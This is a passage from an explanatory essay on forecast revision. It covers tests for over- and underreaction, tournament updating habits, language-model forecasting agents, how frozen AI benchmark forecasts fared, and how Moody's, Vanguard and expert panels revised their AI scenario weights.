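This equals the initial uncertainty. Because every revision before the outcome is zero, Nordhaus's test has no pairs of revisions to compare, and Coibion and Gorodnichenko's has no slope to estimate. A weight can therefore stay fixed until the outcome without any of the three tests detecting it.

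A constant weight that is wrong can fail the movement test by showing too much movement. Suppose a publisher always gives 20% to events that really happen 40% of the time. Expected movement is then 0.28, which is 1.75 times what it should be, so the publisher appears to revise too much even though it never revised before the outcome. For a constant weight p and a true frequency f, the excess movement is (f − p)(1 − 2p). This is zero when p is 50%, so a constant 50% passes the test whatever the true frequency is.

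A single series of forecasts can show that a forecaster revises too much, but not that they revise too little. Under one of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, a rational forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance that their squared changes will add up to more than about 2.2, which would take about 55 moves between 20% and 40%. But a very small total can also be rational, as when a politician goes day after day without a gaffe.

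Detecting underreaction therefore takes many questions. In one simulation, forecasters gave each signal 85% of its proper weight. The movement test detected this underreaction 13% of the time with 10 questions, 25% with 30 and 63% with 100. A test of whether one revision predicts the next detected it only 14% of the time even with 100 questions, because these forecasters did not make later revisions to correct their underreaction.

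The test also requires probabilities. It can't be applied to a growth forecast alone, because a change from 2% to 4% may be large or trivial depending on the range of outcomes the forecaster considered possible.

### Tournament forecasters move too much

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, who had entered 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events. Movement was 20% higher than the fall in uncertainty, and 64% of the forecasters moved their probabilities too much. Among the more active forecasters this habit lasted, with a correlation of 0.71 between excess movement in the first and second halves of the year. Careless entry is an unlikely explanation, because it would have required random errors of about 13 percentage points in forecasts near 50%.

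Movement was closer to the right level in other forecasts. It was about 7% too low in an algorithm's live odds for baseball games and 4.6% too high in prices on the betting exchange Betfair. Excluding the smallest trades reduced the Betfair excess to 1.2%.

The arithmetic of the constant weight shows that excess movement in the tournament doesn't prove people overreacted to news. A forecaster who says 5% about events that happen 20% of the time, and never revises before the outcome is known, produces nearly four times as much movement as she should. If volunteers began with overconfident numbers, the outcomes and their own corrections would create excess movement even if they reacted too slowly to all the news they read.

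### Do frequent revisers forecast better?

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) compared people's updating habits with their accuracy in the same tournament. It covered 515 forecasters who worked alone on 481 questions between 2011 and 2015. Each had revised a forecast on at least ten questions. Half of the 481 questions lasted less than 81 days.

They measured three habits. If a forecaster enters 25%, re-enters 25%, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%, her *frequency* is 3, the number of distinct forecasts including the first. Her *magnitude* is 28 points, the average of her 20-point and 36-point changes. One of her four entries, the repeated 25%, is a *confirmation*. The average forecaster had a frequency of only 2.0 and a magnitude of 20 points, and 19% of entries were confirmations.

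Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions into two halves and used the habits in one half to predict the scores in the other, so that they didn't measure habits and accuracy on the same questions. They repeated this 50 times. The Brier scores here run from 0 to 2, twice the scale used for yes-or-no questions above. The model predicted a score of 0.36 for an untrained forecaster with average habits, 0.33 for one who made 2.8 forecasts per question, and 0.39 for one who made 1.1. It also predicted 0.33 for a forecaster whose typical change was 10 points and 0.39 for one whose typical change was 31 points. Forecasters who more often confirmed their old forecasts had slightly worse scores, but this link was indistinguishable from chance once the model included intelligence and other traits.

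Dividing people at the median of both habits gives four groups:

| Typical revisions | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

Most of the gap between the best and worst groups comes from discrimination (0.119) rather than calibration (0.021). The previous section's constant 20% forecast also fell short on discrimination.

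The frequency and size of revisions seem to matter for different reasons. People who revised often made first forecasts that were no better than other people's, but their last forecasts were much better. People who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so their revisions were small mostly because they had less to correct.

Telling everyone to make small revisions would therefore backfire. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated each person's series of forecasts with every revision shrunk or enlarged by up to 30%, then scored the last forecast. Shrinking the revisions made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20–30% improved scores by just 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have scored better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

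So the same tournament shows slight underreaction by this measure and excess movement by Augenblick and Rabin's. Atanasov and colleagues also ran a version of the movement test, and found that the excess was large among people who made big revisions and close to zero among those who made small ones. This fits the explanation that many people started with poor forecasts that needed large corrections, though it doesn't rule out overreaction to particular news.

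### Revising often, or knowing more?

None of this shows that a given forecaster would improve by revising more often. Frequent revisers also logged in more, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. They may have revised often because they kept learning, and the learning may have improved their forecasts. Revising more often without learning anything new might not help.

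The tournament randomly assigned about half of the participants to receive an hour of training in base rates, combining sources and updating. Trained forecasters were more accurate, and their revisions were 12% smaller and about 15% more frequent, although the difference in frequency could have been chance. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the benefit of training. But the tournament did not randomly assign revision habits. If the training taught people to make better first forecasts, and this also made their revisions smaller, the estimate would attribute some of the benefit of those first forecasts to the smaller revisions.

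The benefit may also shrink as people revise more. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and had a lot of room to improve. Superforecasters averaged 5.1, and among 175 of them the link between frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker and could have been due to chance.

The mix of questions also helped frequent revisers. In 73% of the questions the researchers could classify, timing mattered and the status quo held, so forecasters who lowered their probability of change as the deadline approached would score better. The link between frequent revision and accuracy was nearly as strong on other questions, but only 165 people had answered enough of them. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that small revisions may not suit fields where news is rare but significant, such as drug trials. A major AI release may resemble a trial result more than a gradual shift in public opinion.

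### Weak news and strong news

Findings of overreaction and underreaction may conflict partly because they don't separate weak evidence from strong. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones in a controlled experiment, in betting markets and in financial markets.

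In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a weight of 20%. A minor benchmark result that is 1.1 times as likely if progress will be rapid as if it won't should raise that weight to 21.6%, but a forecaster who treats the result as 1.3 times as likely raises it to 24.5%. A breakthrough that is four times as likely should raise the original 20% to 50%, but a forecaster who treats it as 2.5 times as likely raises it to only 38.5%. The same person has revised too much after the minor result and too little after the breakthrough, and a measure that averages over both kinds of revision could show almost no error.

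Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that economists' average forecast became less sticky after the huge shock of 11 September 2001. An average can lag because some people haven't noticed the news, and everyone noticed the attacks. The result concerns the group, so individuals could still respond too weakly to strong evidence in other cases.

This finding also complicates the advice to revise often. A publisher that reconsiders its weights every week will mostly be looking at weak signals, which people tend to exaggerate. Tournament forecasters who revised often still did well, but they made only two or three forecasts per question over several months, which is much less frequent than weekly revision.

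### Language models revising their own forecasts

Changes in a forecast are easier to track when a language model makes it, because a program can record the probability at every stage. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, built agents that search the web, write down their evidence and current probabilities, clear the rest of their working memory and continue from those notes. In training, they rewarded the agents for handling evidence soundly, regardless of the outcome. They penalised unsupported jumps in probability and counted leaving a forecast unchanged as correct when the research gave no reason to change it.

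The researchers compared the first and last recorded probabilities of two models, which they had trained with different learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. These Brier scores use the 0-to-1 scale:

| Questions | PPO model, first → last | GRPO model, first → last |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (229) | 0.200 → 0.160 | 0.176 → 0.183 |
| FutureX (53) | 0.153 → 0.133 | 0.121 → 0.116 |
| Polymarket-Sim (126) | 0.177 → 0.147 | 0.187 → 0.153 |

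Scores improved in five of the six comparisons, though the PPO model gained little in the last quarter of its research. These revisions all happened within a single research session, so they show that looking things up helps, but not that a model would revisit in July a forecast it made in January.

The exception is the GRPO model on ForecastBench. Its average confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the more likely answer, rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its score became slightly worse. A forecaster who learns something should on average become both more confident and more accurate. Rising confidence without better accuracy is what one would expect from a model biased toward treating new material as support for its first answer. The score change of 0.007 over 229 questions could also be due to chance, and Chai and colleagues did not test for this bias directly.

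Augenblick and Rabin's formula suggests a way to test whether a model revises too little. Let p be the model's current probability and p′ its next one. If a model that starts above 50% tends to go higher, and one that starts below 50% tends to go lower, then (2p − 1)(p − p′) is negative on average, and the model moves too little for the certainty it gains. The *Martingale Score* from He, Shirado and colleagues tests for the same kind of entrenchment by measuring whether a model's current probability predicts its next revision. Such tests don't require outcomes, so researchers could run them today on forecasts for 2030.

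Individual cases show that models can move far from a first forecast. The PPO model was asked whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a given week. It found a reported high of $189.33 and forecast 98%. It then identified that only prices after the market's creation counted, and consulted a betting price that favoured "no". Its forecast fell to 58%, then 47%, then 45%, and the answer was no. The steps shrink much like those of the partial updater, but one series can't show whether the model was adjusting slowly to evidence it already had or still finding new evidence.

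The GRPO model made an even larger change, from 4% to 94%, on whether a character in a television episode would say "leprechaun". Its first forecast was low because the word is rare. It raised the forecast after its information included the fact that a central character was half leprechaun and a high price for "yes" on the prediction market Polymarket. The answer was yes. Part of that revision was copied from other forecasters, who had already updated.

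## How accurate were AI forecasts that were left unrevised?

A tournament in the summer and autumn of 2022 collected forecasts of threats to humanity from 169 people. It stopped accepting updates on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The forecasts have not changed since, so they can be used to test how accurate probabilities about AI remain when nobody revises them as the field develops.

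### Forecasts frozen in October 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked in teams over four months and competed for prizes for accuracy and for the quality of their written reasoning (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025.

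Four of the 38 concerned AI's results on hard tests. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and QuALITY a reading test with long passages. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what happened:

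| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The first three rows seem to give the forecast chance of a score at least as high as the real one. If so, an unbiased forecaster would average 50%, not 100%, because results should land in the upper half of the forecast range as often as in the lower half. The experts averaged 30% on these three tests and the superforecasters 12%, so both groups expected scores that were too low, and the superforecasters missed by much more.

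Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. This is partly because the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

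### A bad start or an old number?

The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold, and that forecast went unrevised for almost three years. It may have been too low given the evidence in October 2022, or it may have been reasonable then and become outdated as new models came out. The gold medal doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a 2.3% forecast scores equally badly under both.

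An old forecast can be compared with a fresh one for the same question. If the fresh one is much closer to the result, revising would have helped. If fresh forecasts keep missing by about as much and in the same direction, people are starting from mistaken assumptions, and more frequent updates won't fix the error. Fresh forecasts have a slight advantage because less can change before the result is known, so it also helps to compare each forecast with others made on the same day from the same evidence.

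The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt came close to testing this. In August 2021 he commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by each June from 2022 to 2025. His *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* recorded a new set of forecasts in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) compared them with the results.

| Best score by 30 June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
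|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | 21% | |
| Best score so far, July 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind, summer 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | about 83% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Hypermind's old forecast for the best 2023 score on the MATH benchmark was 21%, which was almost 49 points too low. Its new forecast missed by less than 6 points. Most of the difference came from one model, Google's Minerva, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. Because a best score can't fall, the old forecast could no longer be right after Minerva.

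The 21% forecast made in 2021 is harder to judge. The same contest had predicted 12.7% for June 2022, far below Minerva's 50.3%. But Minerva's result appeared on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

MMLU is a clearer case of a forecast that was poor from the start. In July 2022, Steinhardt complained that Hypermind's forecast of 72.5% seemed too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. Metaculus users, forecasting that same month with the same public evidence, came within about 3 points of the result, while Hypermind missed by 14. However, a contest participant wondered whether Hypermind's 2022 figure still included entries from 2021 that their owners had never updated, which would mean the forecast was already partly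 out of date.

Steinhardt also compared the frozen tournament forecasts for 2024 with Metaculus forecasts from August 2023, nine months after the freeze. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would be above the experts' 95th percentile. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%.

Carlsmith's limit on how often a probability can grow tenfold implies that the 5% chance of a result above a forecast's 95th percentile should rise to 50% no more than one time in ten. The superforecasters' range for MMLU was therefore probably too low or too narrow from the start, provided that they would have agreed with Metaculus had they updated their forecast. They might not have, since two groups can disagree for years even if both keep their forecasts up to date.

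In their first attempt at the MATH question, in about July 2022, the superforecasters set their 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%, which was clearly too low because Minerva had already scored 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks they may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better only because they had heard about Minerva. The superforecasters raised their numbers by the final stage, in about October. Scoring both stages against the 2024 result would show how much those three months of revision changed their accuracy.

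*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, collected between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Partway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the previous best was 2%. That score was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, so the early median, left unrevised, was more than 16 points too low. The early and late answers came from different people, though, so some of the difference between them may reflect who replied late.

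None of these exercises includes scored answers from the same people to the same question at two dates. The institute's expert panel has started to repeat its questions, but the first one it repeated is about 2040, so the answers can't be scored yet. A crowd's last forecast before a question closes doesn't help either. On Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), the final median was 95% and the result was 94.8%, but the leading scores were already public by then. In July 2022, the site's median for 2024 had been 83%, and a reader of an annual report has to rely on an older forecast of that kind.

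### Too low within months

Some forecasts prove wrong too soon for their age to explain the error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, assessed 18 months of predictions, including his own. He joined the institute's expert panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave lower forecasts than he did on both tests.

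An older forecast was more accurate than Todd's. The median respondent in the survey by Binksmith and colleagues predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. More than six months after that survey, with more evidence available, Todd predicted only 32% for the end of 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. The fast trend continued, and those forecasts were too low. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% is the same size step as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects the next step to add another two points will guess far too low. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. He did this by changing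 his method, and someone who reviewed their forecasts every week with the old method would have kept making the same mistakes.

The panel's forecasts of AI's "time horizon" also soon looked too low. The research organisation METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of human work, before AI's success rate drops below 80%. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the figure was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median. Todd had predicted 6 hours, which in October he considered on track.

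Superforecasters also underestimated company revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters who have just learned that they were too low can easily overcorrect. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies and thinks he may have overshot, although the final figure could still fall within his range.

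The largest miss was on unsolved mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the yearly chance is constant, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution in the first 21 months. Todd gave a 7% chance of one by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He hadn't expected AI to master FrontierMath so fast, and he had thought that problems with known answers would be much easier for AI than problems that need a new idea.

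Todd's first reason is partly about revision. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40% in the year after the researchers' survey, and anyone who thought those problems were a step towards unsolved ones had grounds to move the 2054 forecast earlier. Todd's second reason would have prevented that revision, because a forecaster who believes that a benchmark is weak evidence about original work won't change her forecast when scores rise, however often she checks.

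A new forecast can also rest on old data. The organisers of the 2025 survey told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, the median would have been 72%, halving the error. Epoch AI suggests the rest arose because some respondents argued from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend, and many expected AI companies to keep quiet about models that were good at hacking.

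The same survey understated the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because its figure for OpenAI was four months old. It showed respondents $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was $6.4 billion. They predicted $16 billion for the end of 2025, little more than half of the actual $30.4 billion. The outdated figure matters less here, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

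### Forecasts that stood for a year and held up

Most of the 2025 survey's benchmark forecasts were good, even though nobody revised them for eleven months or more:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = expert reference solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
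| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |

These forecasts aged better than the tournament's partly because they had to last one year instead of two or three. Many respondents also answered just after seeing from o3 how fast AI was advancing, and without those late answers the FrontierMath median would have been far worse. The organisers had found respondents mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. That belief does not seem to explain their accuracy, because respondents who expected such machines later than 2030 did about as well on the questions, if anything slightly better.

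The same people did no better than coin-flippers on a different kind of question, whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score is

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 = 0.258

and saying 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Three answers are far too few to judge anyone by, but they do suggest that skill at predicting test scores doesn't carry over automatically to predicting what the scores will lead to.

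Forecasts of the wider economy have needed little revision so far. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while, and like most forecasters he expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. There haven't been any, even though nearly all his forecasts of AI's abilities over the same period were either right or too low. A report's probability of rapid AI progress could therefore be badly outdated while its forecast of next year's growth is still usable, especially if its authors, like the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, expect growth to differ little between scenarios. Accurate short-term forecasts are weaker support for the same forecasters' predictions for 2030, since someone who expects AI to transform the economy in the 2030s could also have predicted little economic change in 2026.

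Individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions there also concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was enough to beat the no-change formula slightly, but there was no sign that it beat the trend formula. Leaving a forecast on such questions alone for three years loses almost no accuracy, whereas forecasters could have learned a great deal about AI benchmarks in that time.

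### Which questions get asked

The best-known AI forecasts that proved too low were about benchmarks, so they aren't evidence that all AI forecasts run low. Benchmarks are unusual because researchers design them around what current AI can't do, and companies then work to raise their scores. Anthropic, for example, often leads its announcements with SWE-bench. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate (AI gets close to the maximum score) within two years of release. A forecaster who assumes an average rate of technical progress on a test that people are working to beat will usually forecast too low.

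Some questions also can't be scored. OpenAI stopped rating how persuasive its models were in April 2025, so the survey's question about that rating has no answer. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) could use only 69 of 111 questions, because the others had not yet resolved unambiguously. People are also more likely to write a retrospective after a surprise, which adds further selection bias.

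The misses on AI's abilities also share a cause. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and even revenue all rose with the same few generations of models, so one wrong belief about the pace of progress is enough to produce all of these misses.

And plenty of errors ran the other way:

- The 2025 survey's median was 7 points too high on SWE-bench. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, was also too high on that benchmark, predicting 85% by the middle of 2025.
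- The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd, writing later, cites 70–90%, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts he reviewed.
- Survey respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem. The answer was about 0.6%.
- In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, AI did worse than predicted at recognising images that someone had altered to fool it (66.6% against 70.4%).
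- An analysis of 64 Metaculus questions in 2021 found weak and inconclusive signs of a bias towards *faster* progress.

Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were also too optimistic, but only slightly. He estimates that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

So no single correction works for every old AI forecast. For test scores, forecasters already had evidence that they were guessing too low. One tournament participant cited the first results of Steinhardt's contest in 2022, where the MATH score was 50.3% against a forecast of 12.7%, as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The final forecasts were still too low. When people know the direction of their past errors and still err in that direction, the problem is their starting point, and regular updates alone won't fix it.

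The next large batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the AI experts at 9%, though only five AI experts answered. The participants' record so far gives little reason to prefer either number, since the institute found almost no correlation between their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views about the long-term risks.

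## How have AI scenario weights been revised, and did the revisions help?

Few forecasters have put numbers on AI scenarios and then changed them in public. Moody's Analytics and Vanguard have changed the weights on their economic scenarios, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel one question twice, and *AI 2027* has moved its dates several times. Hardly any of these forecasts has reached its date, so readers mostly have to judge the revisions indirectly, by how far a number moved, whether it still refers to the same thing, and what reason the forecaster gave.

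### Moody's Analytics, February to April 2026

Moody's Analytics' February 2026 slide deck, *Macroeconomic Consequences of AI*, describes four scenarios. In the baseline, AI lifts productivity growth to a rate seen in past decades. In "AI falls flat", the bubble in AI shares bursts, the stock market drops by about 25% and a short recession follows. In "job market upheaval", companies adopt fast-improving AI so quickly that job losses cause a recession. In "productivity boon", adoption is just as quick but creates more jobs than it destroys.

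The deck contains two different sets of weights. Those on the scenarios' title slides add up to 100%, with the baseline at 45%. An overview slide lists only the three alternatives, with a higher figure for the upheaval, which leaves 40% for the baseline. *Top economist says companies are close to a ‘Cortés moment’ on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the overview's set on 3 March, with the baseline at 40%. In April, *The Economic Outlook* (Zandi, 2026), by the firm's chief economist, cut the boon to 10% and left the other two alternatives unchanged.

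| Date | Baseline | AI falls flat | Job market upheaval | Productivity boon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, title slides | 45% | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| February, overview slide | 40% (implied) | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| March, from Lichtenberg | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| April, from Zandi | 45% (implied) | 25% | 20% | 10% |

The only clear revision here is a five-point drop in the boon scenario's probability between March and April. The baseline's probability seems to go from 45% to 40% and back, but the first change may only reflect a presentation slide that nobody corrected.

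Moody's described the three alternatives in the same words in February and April, so the lower probability did not come from a change in the scenario's definition. Moody's published no reason for the cut. The war with Iran had pushed up oil prices in the meantime, and Zandi's April slides open with the rising risk of recession, so he may have become gloomier about the economy without changing his mind about AI. The weights don't distinguish a change in his view of the economy from a change in his view of AI. Both the upheaval and the boon assume that AI improves quickly, and their combined weight fell from 35% to 30%.

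The weight that didn't change is just as hard to interpret. When the financial technology company Block said it would cut 40% of its staff, Zandi took it as a sign that businesses were close to committing permanently to AI. Block's share price jumped, and he thought this would encourage others to follow. Yet his weight on the upheaval was 20% both before and after. He may have expected news like this when he chose the number, or he may never have reconsidered it.

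The choice between March's and April's weights makes little difference to the expected Brier score. If April's were right, keeping March's would have added 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, less than a tenth of the penalty in the invented publisher's case.

Nobody can compute the actual score, because Moody's gave the scenarios no deadline and no rule for choosing between them. The closest thing to a dated prediction is a February chart that shows the S&P 500 down 25% by the third quarter of 2026 if AI falls flat. By June, American shares were up roughly 10% for the year, according to a market commentary by Vanguard's Qian Wang and Kevin Khang that accompanies the firm's midyear economic outlook (Saleheen and Ferreira, 2026). That counts against the chart's timetable but doesn't rule out the scenario, since a crash in 2028 would fit Moody's description equally well.

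### Vanguard's scenarios changed along with the weights

Vanguard's 2024 article *AI and demographics* said that AI would probably outweigh the costs of an ageing population and bring a surge in growth. Vanguard (2025) published another set of three weights that December, in a table of stock market returns.

| Scenario | 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI transforms the economy even more than expected | not listed | 10% |
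| AI brings a surge in growth (3% a year in the 2025 version) | 45–55% | 60% |
| Growth carries on much as in the recent past | 10–20% | not listed |
| AI disappoints | 30–40% | 30% (25–30% in the text) |

The total probability of AI succeeding seems to have risen from about 50% to 70%, or to only about 60% if the text's "up to" 60% chance of 3% growth already includes the most optimistic case. Part of the rise may have come about because the 2025 table omits a scenario in which growth continues as before. In the same report, Vanguard sees an 80% chance that growth over the next five years will differ from the consensus forecast, which leaves a 20% chance that it will be close to that forecast. A forecaster who drops a scenario has to give its weight to the others, so their probabilities rise even without new evidence.

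The two versions also cover different periods. The 2024 odds come from research on the period to 2040, while the 2025 table covers stock returns over ten years and the growth forecast behind it covers 2028 to 2035. The weight on disappointment is the easiest to compare, because both versions describe much the same failure. It fell by between 0 and 15 percentage points.

Even a small change there matters to an investor. Vanguard expects shares to return 8–10% a year in the best case, 5–7% in the middle one and between −2% and 2% if AI disappoints. Using the midpoints, the weighted average is

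(0.10 × 9) + (0.60 × 6) + (0.30 × 0) = 4.5%

which agrees with the 4–5% that Vanguard published. Moving five points from disappointment to the middle case raises it to 4.8%.

By June 2026 Vanguard had become more confident, but it published a new growth forecast instead of new scenario weights. Saleheen and Ferreira now expected 3% growth in 2027, whereas the December report had forecast an average of roughly 3% from 2028. They said that companies were spending more on AI than Vanguard had predicted, and that AI looked increasingly likely to transform the economy. Taken at face value, these reasons should have raised the weight on success above 70%. Their midyear summary gives no such figure, so readers still have to rely on the December weights. Official figures will test the 2027 growth forecast early in 2028, but the scenario weights can't be tested until the mid-2030s.

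### The panel's repeated question

Moody's and Vanguard each give a single institutional view, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can show how individuals revise their forecasts, because many of the same people answered the same question twice. That question did not ask them to predict a vote, unlike the panel's question about the three scenarios for 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how much AI will matter by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. 264 of them answered both times. They used a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. Each respondent spread their probability over the levels, and their expected level is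 the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities.

| Group | Expected level, 2025 | Expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Moving 20% of the probability up one level would produce a rise of 0.20. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 as most likely in 2025 and level 8 in 2026.

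Of the 264 respondents, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. One point is a large difference on this scale, so staying within it doesn't necessarily mean a stable view. The 74% would include someone who was sure in 2025 that AI would matter as much as credit cards and sure in 2026 that it would matter as much as electricity.

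Augenblick and Rabin's movement test gives a rough check, because it also works for expected levels if variance replaces p(1 − p). Since 26% of the participants moved by more than one point, the average squared revision was above 0.26. The experts' average forecast in 2026 put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9, 11% on level 10 and the rest lower, which gives a variance of about 1.3. So sound forecasters would have had to resolve roughly a fifth of their uncertainty about 2040 in nine months. That is possible in an eventful year, but it seems likelier that many people gave a different answer mainly because they were working it out afresh and couldn't remember their first answer. Individual answers may therefore have moved too much even though the average stayed steady.

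Among the experts whose forecasts really didn't change, one may have followed nine months of news and found AI advancing about as fast as she had expected, while another may have relied on the same gut feeling both times.

A question where the evidence has clearly changed would distinguish between them. In the same survey, the institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, and the median expert thought there was a 50% chance of this by 2030. The best model reached just over three hours in May. That leaves about 1.4 doublings, or roughly six months at the rates *AI 2027* was assuming in April. If the trend holds and the institute asks again in 2027, an expert who still answers 2030 probably hasn't been following the evidence.

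The panel gave its second answers before most of this year's news, including AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and has not yet had a chance to update them. In the next wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked instead about catastrophic risks, cybercrime and restrictions on AI models.

### The AI Futures Project changes direction

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with several colleagues, each publish a probability distribution for when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, instead of weighting scenarios as the economists do. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Choosing a deadline turns the distribution into a scenario weight. For example, a median of late 2029 means a weight of about 50% on "Automated Coder by the end of 2029".

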